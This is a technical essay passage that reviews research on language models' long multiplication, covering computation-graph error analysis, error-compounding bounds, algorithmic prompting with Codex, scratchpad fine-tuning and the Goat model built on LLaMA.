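To examine steps instead of digits, Dziri and colleagues represent long multiplication as a computation graph. Each node is a number that appears in the calculation, and arrows connect it to the numbers that produced it. For 7 × 49, the graph starts with the digits 7, 4 and 9. One node holds 7 × 9 = 63, and two more hold the 3 to write down and the 6 to carry. Later nodes hold 7 × 4 = 28 and 28 + 6 = 34, and the last holds 343, formed by joining 34 and 3. The only operations are single-digit multiplication, addition, taking the last digit, carrying and joining digits together.

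The graph gives several measures of difficulty. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of operations, and its average parallelism is the number of nodes divided by the depth. Accuracy fell as average parallelism rose. In 2026, Balter and colleagues found a simpler predictor, the total number of digits multiplied by the number of non-zero digits. This product is 49 for 397 × 4429 and 21 for 400 × 4400, which has the same number of digits but takes much less work.

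Dziri and colleagues tested models between January and May 2023, with 500 problems for each task. On 3-digit by 3-digit products, ChatGPT got 55% right and GPT-4 got 59%. GPT-4's accuracy on 4-digit by 4-digit products was 4%, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025). Solved examples that left out the steps barely helped. Examples that showed the steps helped GPT-4 for most problem sizes, but its accuracy still fell to zero as the numbers grew.

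A constant error rate per step can't explain that fall. By the same count that gives fifty steps for 5-digit numbers, multiplying 3-digit numbers takes 18 steps and multiplying 4-digit numbers takes 32. A score of 59% on 18 steps implies 97.1% accuracy per step, which would give a score of 39% on 32 steps. To score 4%, GPT-4 would have had to get almost one step in ten wrong instead of one in 34. It may not have been following the steps at all, since the basic prompt asked only for the product.

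When a model does write out its steps, researchers can check each node of its graph. Dziri and colleagues sort the nodes into four categories. The examples below come from the addition in 7 × 49, where the correct carry is 6.

| Category | Inputs | Calculation | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | Right | Right | Right | 28 + 6 = 34 |
| Local error | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 28 + 6 = 33 |
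| Propagation error | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 28 + 5 = 33 |
| Restoration error | Usually wrong | Wrong | Right | 28 + 5 = 34 |

Dziri and colleagues applied this method to GPT-4 with worked examples in its prompt and to GPT-3 after fine-tuning on written steps. Almost all nodes near the start of the graph were fully correct, but the share fell towards zero further along. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. They conclude that the models could do single steps but failed to plan and combine them.

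The error counts support only the first half of that conclusion. In a propagation error, the model does the right calculation with a wrong number from an earlier step. One slip near the start can cause a long series of these errors, even in a model that combines the steps perfectly. A model that failed to shift its partial products would make an error at the shift, even when its inputs were right. So the pattern fits a model that has a procedure but often slips at least as well as it fits a model that can't combine the steps.

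### GPT-3 after 1.8 million products

The fine-tuning experiments give better evidence. Dziri and colleagues generated all multiplication problems up to 3 digits by 3 digits or 4 digits by 2 digits, about 1.8 million. They set aside a tenth for validation and a tenth for testing, and trained GPT-3 to answer the rest directly. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but Quanta Magazine reports that it got 2% of 4-digit by 3-digit problems right.

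Compounding errors would again give a very different result. If the fine-tuned model solved 99% of 3-digit by 3-digit problems, which take 18 steps, the same accuracy per step would let it solve 98.7% of 4-digit by 3-digit problems, which take 24. The model must have learned something that worked only for the sizes in its training data. So fine-tuning neither brought out a general procedure that GPT-3 already had nor taught it one.

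Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on written steps, using problems of up to 3 digits by 2 digits. The working listed each single-digit product with its carry, assembled the partial products and added them. GPT-3 was again almost perfect on the problem sizes in its training data and failed on larger ones. Of its correct answers to 4-digit by 2-digit problems, 82.3% had at least one mistake in the working, so the model probably did not compute them from the written steps. Dziri and colleagues suggest that it had memorised many products in pre-training.

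Dziri and colleagues also tested whether the models needed more training, since small networks sometimes discover a general rule long after they have fitted their training examples, which is called grokking. They extended the direct-answer training to 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, and the training on written steps to 40 passes, for $40,000. Neither run improved accuracy on larger problems. To test whether GPT-3's way of splitting numbers into tokens caused the errors, they also trained GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, from random weights with one token per digit. It trained on 90 million products of up to 4 digits by 4 digits and still failed on 3-digit by 3-digit problems.

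Their broader claim is that transformers multiply by matching parts of a problem to calculations they saw in training. They found that the calculations needed for a test problem had appeared more often in the training data when the model got the problem right. This is a correlation, and problems with many repeated or zero digits may be both more familiar and easier. The claim also depends on how the working is written. In their example, 35 × 90, the two partial products are added in a single line, 0 + 3150 = 3150, without writing the carries. That is harmless here, but for larger numbers it leaves the model with one much bigger step, like the one that the network with 10.6 million weights failed at. A failure with this working doesn't show that GPT-3 would fail with every kind.

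### A theoretical bound on accuracy

Dziri and colleagues also prove that accuracy must fall as problems get longer, under certain assumptions. They treat multiplication by an *n*-digit number as *n* separate products, each of the other number by one digit, followed by a sum. Suppose each product is wrong with probability *ε*, the errors are independent and the model always adds correctly. Then the probability of a correct answer is at most

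*c*ₙ + (1 − *ε*)ⁿ(1 − *c*ₙ),

where *c*ₙ limits the chance that wrong partial products happen to add up to the right total. That limit shrinks tenfold with each extra digit, so the bound tends to zero. It is the compounding formula with a small allowance for luck.

Carrying is different because each step uses the result of the one before. For chains like this, let *s*ₙ be the probability that the calculation is correct after *n* steps, and let *c* be the greatest chance of returning to the correct value after a mistake. Then

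*s*ₙ ≤ (1 − *ε*)*s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*(1 − *s*ₙ₋₁),

and the bound approaches *c*/(*c* + *ε*) as the chain gets longer. Dziri and colleagues argue that *c* is much smaller than *ε*, because a wrong number rarely leads to the right one by accident. That makes the limit close to zero.

A model that checks its work can recover from mistakes. If it makes a mistake in 2% of steps and then has an 18% chance at each later step of returning to the correct value, its accuracy levels off at 90%, however long the problem is. Without recovery, its accuracy would be 36% after fifty steps and still falling. The formula *p*ᴺ therefore underestimates the accuracy of a model that can correct itself. A small amount of training could raise exact match by making the model check its work more often, even if its first attempt at each step is no more accurate.

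The theorems also don't specify the value of *ε*. A model that made an average of one error per million steps, and never corrected any, would still have an even chance of correctly multiplying two numbers of almost 600 digits. The proofs apply to any procedure with a fixed rate of independent errors, so they don't identify a problem size at which language models must fail.

### Errors that lead to more errors

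Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models didn't need to plan or recall facts, so a wrong total had to come from a mistake in carrying out the steps.

Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, which had 4 to 32 billion weights, were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns, so accuracy on individual turns was falling as the task went on.

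The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the model's own mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones and varied the share that were wrong. With an entirely correct history, models still did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at the start, though this decline nearly vanished in models with more than 200 billion weights. Adding wrong answers to the history lowered accuracy further, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training on next-token prediction, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

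The Qwen3 models did not show this effect in thinking mode, where they write out reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue the pattern in the text. It may also have helped that their earlier reasoning is removed between turns, since deleting the history helped the ordinary models too. Asking ordinary models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

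The experiment used running totals over many turns, so the size of the effect could be different in a single written multiplication. If the effect occurs there, a wrong partial product would make the next one more likely to be wrong, in addition to making the sum wrong. Exact-match accuracy would then fall faster than *p*ᴺ as numbers get longer. It would also recover faster when fine-tuning removed the early errors, so a small amount of training could also have a large effect this way, without teaching a procedure.

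Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could handle in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, could handle no more than six. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the compounding formula held, GPT-5 would make about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, compared with one in 540 for Gemini. These error rates reflect both the models' slips and any corrections they made before answering.

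### Multiplication by current models

A multiplication score means little unless we know the size of the numbers and the form of the answer. GPT-4 scored 67% on the multiplication problems in Yuan and colleagues' 2023 test, which is between its scores on 2-digit and 5-digit products in Liu and Low's test. We also need to know whether the model could use a calculator or run code, since a correct product obtained that way doesn't show that the model itself can multiply. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models often use such tools for large calculations.

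Models that write out their steps have improved quickly. In late 2024, a University of Waterloo expert interviewed in AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024) said that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 struggled with numbers of more than nine digits, and that GPT-4o had struggled with only four. By October 2026, the models in Mohsenvand's test could handle 20 digits. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes about 800 steps by the school method. At the error rate implied by GPT-5's results on Sinha and colleagues' task, a model would complete that many steps without a mistake about 92% of the time. The comparison is rough, because looking up and adding a 2-digit number isn't the same as a step of multiplication. But if the newer models had no calculator or code to help them, it suggests that they needed only a modest further gain in reliability.

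Models have also improved at answering directly, without written working, though on much shorter numbers. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026), Qwen3.5-397B saw ten solved examples, had to answer immediately, and got 90.6% of 4-digit by 4-digit products right. The researchers ran the model themselves and started its reply with "Answer:", which left no room for working or a calculator. Bolton and colleagues also ruled out working and tools by running small models themselves and limiting each answer to ten tokens. Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of 3-digit by 3-digit products right, and Gemma 4 E2B got 2.6%.

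## Prompting with no change to the weights

A prompt changes a model's input but not its weights. If a new prompt makes a model accurate at long multiplication, the weights must already have been able to support every step the model wrote. But the prompt may have supplied the procedure, so the gain doesn't show that the weights already encoded it.

Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) ran the most informative experiment, in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*. They gave code-davinci-002, a version of Codex, two worked multiplications followed by a new problem. The answers in the examples had five and six digits, and at least one factor in every problem was below 1,000. The model got 79.7% of problems with 7-digit answers right, compared with 5.5% using the best of the simpler prompts they tried.

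Zhou and colleagues tested about 100 problems at each answer length, so the 79.7% could be off by about eight points either way, which is far too little to explain the gap. The experiment is weaker evidence of length generalisation, since seven digits is only one more than in the examples. They stopped there because the working for longer problems would not fit in the 8,000 tokens the model could handle at once.

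### The prompt step by step

The product 397 × 4429 has seven digits, so it is the kind of problem they tested. Working it out by the method in the prompt would go as follows.

```
Split 4429 into groups of at most three digits: 4 and 429

4 × 397 = 1588

429 × 397:
  9 × 397 = 3573, add no zeros:    3573
  2 × 397 = 794,  add one zero:    7940
  4 × 397 = 1588, add two zeros:   158800
  3573 + 7940 = 11513
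  11513 + 158800 = 170313

Add three zeros to 1588, because 4 stands for 4000:
  1588000 + 170313 = 1758313
```

The real working is much longer, because the prompt spells out every addition column by column. For the hundreds column of 3573 + 7940, the model would write that 5 + 9 + 1 = 15, that 15 is more than 10, that the last digit of 15 is 5, and that (15 − 5)/10 = 1, which is the new carry. The notation resembles Python code. For example, "Len(FN)=3" means that the first number has three digits left to process.

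The prompt doesn't explain how to multiply 397 by 9. Working digit by digit would take about *n*² steps for two *n*-digit numbers, so Zhou and colleagues looked for larger steps that Codex could already do. They tested Codex on products of a one-digit number and a longer one, with no examples in the prompt. Accuracy fell sharply once the longer number had more than three digits, so the method splits long numbers into groups of three. The prompt supplied the grouping, the zeros and the rules for addition, but the small products had to come from the weights.

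The working for 397 × 4429 has four such products and three additions. If those seven calculations were equally hard and nothing else could go wrong, Codex would need to get each one right about 97% of the time to solve 79.7% of whole problems.

The simpler prompt that scored 5.5% also showed a way to multiply. Its first example was:

```
128 × 367 = 128 × (300 + 60 + 7)
          = 128 × 300 + 128 × 60 + 128 × 7
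          = 38400 + 7680 + 896
          = 46976
```

This is nearly the same as Goat's method, except that it adds all three partial products in one line. Zhou and colleagues got the explanations for their simpler prompts by giving a model the phrase "let's think step by step". So a language model could already write an outline of long multiplication, but with that outline in the prompt, Codex still got about 19 of every 20 problems with 7-digit answers wrong.

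The large gain from the detailed prompt therefore probably came from breaking the work into smaller steps, rather than from the prompt's length alone. In a separate test on addition and subtraction, Zhou and colleagues filled a prompt as long as the detailed one with solved problems that showed no working, and accuracy was no better than with only six such problems.

### Ambiguous carries

Even the steps of addition are hard to infer from a few examples. For 182 + 376, an example from Zhou and colleagues, a brief scratchpad would show that 2 + 6 gives a carry of 0 and 8 + 7 gives a carry of 1. A reader who knows addition will see the usual rule, which is to carry 1 when the column's sum reaches 10, but the two columns also fit a rule that the second column always carries, or that a column carries unless both digits are even. A model that follows either of these other rules will get new sums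 wrong even if it copies the layout perfectly.

Zhou and colleagues tried a scratchpad of this kind as a prompt for addition. Other researchers had designed the format for fine-tuning, in which a model sees many more examples. It did extremely badly as a prompt with three examples. Accuracy rose a great deal when Zhou and colleagues kept the layout but showed how each digit and carry was calculated.

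They also removed details from their full prompt one at a time. The model became less accurate when the prompt left out the equation for the carry, or when it required the model to find the digit at a different position in each step. The full prompt avoids this second problem by having the model copy the remaining digits each time and always take the last one.

They argue that the brief scratchpad fails because its rigid format keeps the model from using sums it has memorised, without making the rules clear enough for the model to follow instead. If that's right, a prompt can make a model look less capable than it is, and a failure under one worked example is poor evidence that the model lacks the skill.

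### Whether the model follows the prompt

A worked example might only remind a model which task to do. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research on other language tasks in which mismatching the questions and answers in a prompt made little difference, which suggests those models weren't learning the task from the examples. They ran several checks on addition to find out whether Codex was learning from its examples. Three worked examples with answers of up to five digits had brought its accuracy on 19-digit answers to 90.5%, compared with 9.5% for solved examples without working.

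Whenever the final answer was right, every intermediate step was right too. Zhou and colleagues then put mistakes into the examples. In 128 + 367, for instance, the first column became 8 + 6 + 0 = 15 instead of 8 + 7 + 0 = 15. Mistakes in only some of the steps lowered accuracy only slightly, but when every step had a mistake of this kind, accuracy fell to nearly zero. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model was following the algorithm in the prompt. If the prompt had only reminded it of addition, it should have ignored the mistakes.

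The test is good evidence that the examples mattered, but it doesn't clearly show whether Codex could learn a new rule, because the altered examples still ended with the correct total, 495. A model that copied the pattern exactly, writing the second digit one too low and then making the sum one too high, would have got its answers right. Codex more likely copied the digit error from the prompt and then added correctly, using arithmetic from its weights.

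Codex evidently also relied on what it had learned in pre-training about the usual meanings of words in the prompt. When Zhou and colleagues replaced "Len" and "Max" in a shortened version of the prompt with the meaningless "VBZ" and "UXO", accuracy dropped. It dropped much further when they used "Str" and "Min", which have other meanings in code. The worked examples were otherwise the same and showed what each word stood for.

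The model's remaining mistakes in addition were mostly in copying. It never added two digits incorrectly or miscopied a carry in any problem. It copied the unprocessed digits of the second number correctly in 97.9% of all problems, but in only 46% of the ones it answered incorrectly. Most mistakes came early in the working, when many digits were left to copy.

These checks all used addition. In multiplication, the small products came directly from the weights, so mistakes in the examples might have affected Codex's answers less often.

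### Asking GPT-4 for steps

Researchers can also prompt a model to work step by step without describing the steps. In May 2023, Liu and Low added "Solve it step by step" to the multiplication problems they gave GPT-4. GPT-4 responded with the long multiplication taught in schools, which means it could produce the procedure at least in outline. Its accuracy hardly improved, because it made mistakes in carrying out the procedure. Liu and Low found that it commonly misaligned digits, miscopied numbers, and miscalculated the products of a long number and a single digit.

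GPT-4's direct answers to simpler problems fit this account. It correctly multiplied a 16-digit number by a single digit 61.5% of the time, so its partial products could easily be wrong when the numbers were long. It correctly added two 16-digit numbers 94.1% of the time, but a 16-digit and an 8-digit number only 9.4% of the time. Liu and Low suggest that tokenization may be the cause, since grouping digits from the left can misalign numbers of different lengths. Partial products often differ in length, which would make adding them harder than GPT-4's score on equal lengths suggests.

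Mistakes in the written steps don't explain everything, however. GPT-4 sometimes gave the right answer after incorrect steps, so it can't always have computed the answer from those steps. GPT-3 did the same after Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned it on written steps. Written steps also don't help if the model can't do the arithmetic in them, a limit that Balter and colleagues point out for this kind of prompting in general.

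Liu and Low next gave GPT-4 three worked examples in Goat's format, then asked for 58061 × 3569. GPT-4 split 3569 into 3000 + 500 + 60 + 9, found the partial products 174183000, 29030500, 3483660 and 522549, and added them one at a time to reach the correct answer, 207219709. They report that GPT-4 was right more often with these examples than with its usual method, but they give no accuracy figure for either.

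Goat's format should especially reduce the first kind of mistake, because it writes each partial product on one line with all its zeros, so the model doesn't have to line up shifted rows. It also never adds more than two numbers at once, unlike the worked examples in Dziri and colleagues' tests, with which GPT-4 still failed on larger numbers. One of the three examples is printed with an error, "9461 × 600" instead of "9461 × 60". GPT-4 still solved the new problem correctly, much as Codex tolerated occasional mistakes in its examples.

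A prompt can improve multiplication without mentioning a procedure. In informal tests in 2023, GPT-4 multiplied 3-digit numbers correctly more often when its reply first restated the problem ("The product of 397 and 442 is") than when it gave only a number. Restating a problem adds no information about how to multiply, so the gain must have come from something the weights already supported.

### Prompts and reasoning models, 2025–2026

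Zhou and colleagues expected that models with room for more text could turn longer explanations into better reasoning. Models now have that room, but many also write long explanations without being shown an example. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared models that reason at length with models that reason little or not at all. Both groups were excellent at addition. On multiplication, division and a few harder operations, no model without reasoning scored above 60% on a measure based on relative error. Models did better when they could reason at length, but they used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. Even 5,000 tokens would have filled most of the space Codex had for its prompt and answer together.

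The user doesn't supply the working in these cases, so the procedure must come from the models' weights. This is better evidence of knowledge than Codex's success with a detailed prompt. It doesn't show when the models learned the procedure, because developers train reasoning models specifically to write out their work.

Small models still benefit from a prompt that contains the method. *Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Qwen-2.5 with 3 billion weights, which answered 473 × 45 with 21385 under greedy decoding. When the prompt included a suitable explanation, it gave the correct answer, 21285. Sampling its answers also raised its chance of being right, with or without the explanation. So Qwen could sometimes reach the correct product without the explanation, and the explanation made it more likely to do so. This is only one problem, so it doesn't show how often the prompt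 would help.

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still reports that language models quickly fail at multiplication as the numbers grow. The solutions it lists go beyond prompting and include training data with detailed steps, writing digits in reverse order, self-improvement methods, and symbolic components that do the arithmetic.

### Carrying out a procedure and knowing it

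By the criteria of OpenAI's researchers and *The Master Key Hypothesis*, Codex already had the skill, because a prompt was enough to bring it out.

That verdict is sound if the skill is carrying out long multiplication from instructions. Codex succeeded with its weights frozen, so it must already have had that skill. If someone had fine-tuned the same model on a few worked problems and reached 79.7%, we would know that the fine-tuning hadn't needed to create the ability to do the steps. It could have stored in the weights what the prompt had supplied.

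But the verdict goes too far if it means that Codex knew how to multiply. A computer can run any program we load into it, but that doesn't mean the program was already on the machine. Similarly, a language model that can follow detailed instructions might correctly apply the rules of an unfamiliar card game if given them, and its success would show that it could read and follow rules.

Prompting is therefore stronger evidence of what a model has already learned when the prompt gives less help. "Solve it step by step" contains no method, so GPT-4 must have got long multiplication from its weights. The three worked examples in Goat produced more correct answers, but they are weaker evidence that GPT-4 had already learned the method, because they demonstrated it. Frequent slips is the best of the four explanations for GPT-4's failed multiplication, because the model used a procedure when prompted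 but made too many mistakes to finish.

Codex is harder to classify because it falls somewhere between a model that hasn't combined the parts and one that often makes mistakes. It could do the small products and interpret the notation. If it also wrote the explanations in the simpler prompt, it could outline the whole method as well. But it seems to have lacked a version of the method with steps small enough for it to do reliably.

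### Learning in context as teaching

Many researchers would object to treating a successful prompt as a sign of a latent skill. They would say that a model that learns from examples in its prompt has been taught, like a pupil who copies a method from the board. Zhou and colleagues take this view, calling the process teaching in their paper's title and comparing it to the way children learn arithmetic in school. *Large Language Models* similarly treats prompting and fine-tuning as two ways of giving a model extra knowledge for a task, with prompting done when someone uses the model and fine-tuning done in a second phase of training.

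Some of Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that their prompts taught Codex something rather than only reminding it of what it could already do. Codex did better at subtraction when the prompt contained two worked additions as well as four worked subtractions. It did about as well with six subtractions, so the additions were apparently good substitutes for more subtraction examples. Zhou and colleagues also had Codex multiply by repeated addition, turning 3 × 7 into 7 + 7 + 7. A prompt that showed only this conversion was much less effective than one that also included worked additions of two and three numbers. Codex could already add short numbers, so the extra examples should have made little difference if it had needed only a reminder.

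The main reply to this objection is that the prompt doesn't change the model permanently. Without the prompt, Codex is as bad at long multiplication as before, whereas a pupil who has learned the method can use it the next day. If teaching means changing the weights so that they support a new skill, a prompt can't teach. That definition is reasonable when the question is what later training adds to a model, but it doesn't settle where the procedure came from. The objection is right on that point, because the detailed prompt gave Codex information about how to multiply, and two examples were enough to convey it.

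This also makes success after a few training examples weaker evidence that the model already knew the method. If two worked problems can convey the method to a model whose weights don't change, a short fine-tune might convey it to a model that didn't know it.

Researchers could help separate the two possibilities by testing models on an invented operation, such as long multiplication with 1 added to every digit product, with an equally detailed prompt. No model would have seen this procedure in pre-training. If a model did as well on it as on ordinary multiplication, it would not need prior knowledge of the whole method to succeed with the original prompt. If it did much worse, familiarity with multiplication probably helped the original prompt work, although the model might also just find the altered digit products harder.

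## Fine-tuning on worked steps: scratchpads and Goat

Unlike a prompt, fine-tuning on worked examples changes the model's weights, so the model can afterwards write out the method without an example to copy. Fine-tuning can also use a hundred thousand or a million examples generated by a program, while a prompt has room for only a few. This makes high accuracy easier to reach, but the result is harder to interpret because that many examples could teach the model a method it had never encountered.

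### Addition on a scratchpad

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned language models to write intermediate steps in what they called a scratchpad. They did this because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation before each token, however hard the problem is, so a model that writes more tokens before its answer does more computation.

Their main arithmetic task was addition. For 29 + 57, a training example contained these steps:

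```
2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0
2 + 5 , 6 C: 1
, 8 6 C: 0
0 8 6
```

The number after "C" is the carry. The second line shows that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, and the third line shows that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. The spaces make every digit a separate token.

Nye and colleagues used models with 2 million to 1 billion weights, all pre-trained on web pages and dialogue. They fine-tuned each on 100,000 addition problems with numbers of up to eight digits, for 5,000 updates of 32 examples, or 1.6 passes through the data. Above a certain size, the models that wrote out their steps in a scratchpad could solve new problems of the same lengths. Models trained on answers alone failed even at a billion weights. On 9-digit and 10-digit numbers, the answer-only models failed completely, while the scratchpad models improved with size.

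The steps might have helped by giving the model more information about addition during training, or by letting it write out intermediate work during the test. To separate these effects, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned to use a scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. The earlier scratchpad training brought no significant benefit. So the models had learned to add by writing out the steps, and had not gained an ability to add long numbers internally that direct-answer training could use. In another version of the abstract, Nye and colleagues attribute the gain partly to each token being easier to predict, though the model has to predict many more of them.

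Zhou and colleagues found that a scratchpad of this kind did extremely badly as a prompt, because three examples left the rule for carrying ambiguous. Fine-tuning on a hundred thousand examples makes the rule much less ambiguous. The comparison is loose because the models were different, but it suggests that fine-tuning helped partly by teaching the rule.

### Polynomials and programs

Nye and colleagues' second task required some multiplication. The model had to evaluate a polynomial such as −7*x*² + 7*x* + 5 at *x* = 1, either directly or by first writing down the value of each term. With four examples in its prompt, a model with 137 billion weights got 8.8% right when answering directly and 20.1% with steps. A model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on 10,000 polynomials, got 31.8% directly and 50.7% with steps. Even with steps, the fine-tuned model got about half the problems wrong,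 perhaps because the steps were too large. A cubic term takes three multiplications, and the scratchpad gave only its final value.

Nye and colleagues also trained models to predict the output of Python programs by writing out the value of every variable after each line. When the training data came from only 374 programming problems, the model with 137 billion weights solved 5.1% of test problems with the steps and 10.3% without them. After they added about 17,000 programs that the model itself had written, it solved 17.3% with the steps and 5.1% without them. A few hundred problems weren't enough for even a large model to carry out this procedure reliably, although it could already write programs.

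An experiment with simpler, computer-generated programs shows how easily a test can hide a skill. With three worked examples in the prompt, the same large model scored close to zero because it called the final value "v0", while the test looked for a variable named "output". When Nye and colleagues accepted either name, the model scored 26.5%, compared with 11% for direct answers. Fine-tuning on 400 programs raised the score with steps to 41.5%. The model could therefore reach well over half of that score before fine-tuning, although under the original scoring the whole skill would have seemed to come from fine-tuning.

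### Learnable and unlearnable tasks

Liu and Low applied the same idea to multiplication when they made Goat from LLaMA-7B. To find out which arithmetic tasks LLaMA could learn to answer directly, they first fine-tuned it on each task separately. They called a task learnable if the model became accurate enough within a set number of passes through the training data.

The learnable tasks were copying, comparing and ordering numbers, splitting a number by place value (4536 into 4000 + 500 + 30 + 6), addition, subtraction, and multiplication or division by a single digit. Multiplication and division of two multi-digit numbers were unlearnable, except in easy cases such as 857483 × 400, where one number has a single non-zero digit.

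"Unlearnable" here means too slow to learn with this model and amount of training. LLaMA did reach about 90% accuracy on direct answers to 2-digit by 2-digit products after nearly ten passes through the training set, but with written steps it needed only one. The training set contained every such problem, so the model could have memorised the answers, and Liu and Low describe the direct-answer result as overfitting.

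Noam Wies and colleagues showed theoretically that some tasks a network can't learn from answers alone become learnable when the training examples show intermediate steps, provided the number of simple sub-tasks grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Liu and Low cite this result to support their approach, which breaks long multiplication into five stages that use only learnable tasks.

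Goat works out 397 × 4429 in five stages. It copies the problem out of the question (extraction), breaks 397 into 300 + 90 + 7 (splitting), and writes out one multiplication for each part (expansion). It then computes each partial product by multiplying by a single digit and copying zeros onto the end (product), and adds the results two at a time (term-by-term addition).

### How Liu and Low trained Goat

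Goat was trained on about a million problems, with written steps for the tasks that needed them. Only some were long multiplications, with products of up to 12 digits. The rest were division, multiplication by one digit, and addition and subtraction of numbers with up to 16 digits. Much of the rest was still practice for long multiplication, because Goat's steps for it include addition and multiplication by one digit.

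Liu and Low chose the numbers so that each order of magnitude was equally likely. They also had ChatGPT write hundreds of ways to phrase a question, so that Goat would respond to both "24 * 79 =" and "Please work out 24 times 79".

Goat is a LLaMA model fine-tuned with LoRA matrices of rank 64. It was trained for one pass over the full dataset, or about 7,800 updates of 128 examples each. The training can be done on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. When trained only on 8-digit addition, the model reached near-perfect accuracy with 100,000 examples and about an hour and a half on one card.

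The figure of a million examples is weak evidence of how many Goat needed. Liu and Low recommend generating more data than necessary and stopping when the training loss no longer falls, which for Goat happened after about a million examples. Goat may have learned the order of the steps much earlier and only become more reliable at them during the rest of the training.

### Results against GPT-4

Liu and Low gave Goat and GPT-4 the same questions in May 2023. The table shows exact match on multiplication.

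| Size of the two numbers | Goat | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 digits | 97.8% | 30.3% |
| 4 × 4 digits | 96.9% | 5.3% |
| 5 × 5 digits | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| 6 × 6 digits | 96.8% | 0.0% |
| 4 × 8 digits | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 × 16 digits | 99.7% | 61.5% |

GPT-4 answered directly, while Goat wrote out its steps for every size except the last. The table therefore shows that Goat could multiply, but not how much the fine-tuning added. The natural way to measure that would be to compare Goat with LLaMA-7B before fine-tuning, with a few examples in Goat's format in its prompt.

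Goat's accuracy hardly changed from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 digits, although the number of partial products doubled. Its error rate was almost four times as high on 4 × 8 problems as on 6 × 6 problems, even though the 4 × 8 problems take fewer steps. They have at most four partial products and three additions, while 6 × 6 problems have up to six and five. If Goat made errors at a constant rate per step, it should have done better on the 4 × 8 problems. The partial products are an unlikely cause, since Goat was almost always right when it multiplied a 16-digit number by one digit. Uneven coverage of the two sizes in the training data might explain the difference, in which case Goat's reliability depended on training with particular sizes as well as on the method.

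### Removing the steps one at a time

To find out which stages mattered, Liu and Low trained more models on 4-digit by 4-digit multiplication and left out one stage at a time. They used a simpler question format so that the wording would not affect the results.

Without any written steps, accuracy stayed at zero throughout training. Leaving out the splitting or the expansion made little difference, so the model could do those steps without writing them down. Writing out the term-by-term addition mattered most. A model trained without it has to sum as many as four partial products in one step.

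Addition was also the weak point for the small network that usually failed to sum as many as nine terms in one line. Models can make mistakes even with two terms. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to find 62 × 79 by the school method. It wrote the correct partial products, 558 and 4340, but added them to get 4858 instead of 4898.

The score of zero without steps is the paper's clearest evidence on whether LLaMA already had the skill. If LLaMA had been able to multiply 4-digit numbers internally, training on direct answers should have brought that ability out, and even partial success would have raised accuracy above zero. Bai and colleagues found the same failure in much smaller networks. But this inference applies only to direct answers, and LLaMA may still have been able to multiply by writing out the steps, or come close to it, before Liu and Low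 trained it.

### Longer numbers

Liu and Low tested Goat on adding numbers longer than the 16-digit maximum in its training data. Its accuracy fell gradually as the numbers grew from 17 digits upward. They conclude that the model has limited ability to extrapolate and is unlikely to give reasonable answers far outside its training range.

But Goat adds without written steps, so the test doesn't show whether its written multiplication would extend to longer numbers. The multi-digit products in the results table have at most 12 digits, within the range of the training data. Longer multiplications would probably be less accurate too, since they depend on longer additions.

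A model's failure on longer numbers can also come from the layout of its steps. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) used a different layout for multiplying a long number by a one- or three-digit number. Models trained on long numbers of up to 50 digits could then multiply 100-digit numbers by these short ones. Keeping the second number short avoids the growing list of partial products in ordinary long multiplication, but the result shows that a model trained on worked steps can sometimes work with longer numbers than it has seen.

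### The same data with other base models

Liu and Low also fine-tuned the older open models Bloom, OPT, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia on the same dataset with the same settings. All of them did poorly, and even on addition of long numbers, which LLaMA learned easily, their training loss stayed much higher than LLaMA's.

This dependence on the base model seems to favour the view that fine-tuning drew on something LLaMA had and the others lacked. Liu and Low think this was mainly its tokeniser, which makes every digit a separate token. The other models' tokenisers group digits, and most do so irregularly.

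| Model | 74815 | 7481 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 7, 4, 8, 1, 5 | 7, 4, 8, 1 |
| Bloom | 748, 15 | 748, 1 |
| OPT and GPT-J | 748, 15 | 7, 481 |
| Pythia and GPT-NeoX | 7, 48, 15 | 7, 481 |

The tokenisers in the last two rows can group a number's earlier digits differently when another digit is added to the end, which makes even addition harder. Liu and Low cite earlier experiments in which models with irregular tokens barely learned to add 2-digit numbers and scored zero on numbers of five digits or more.

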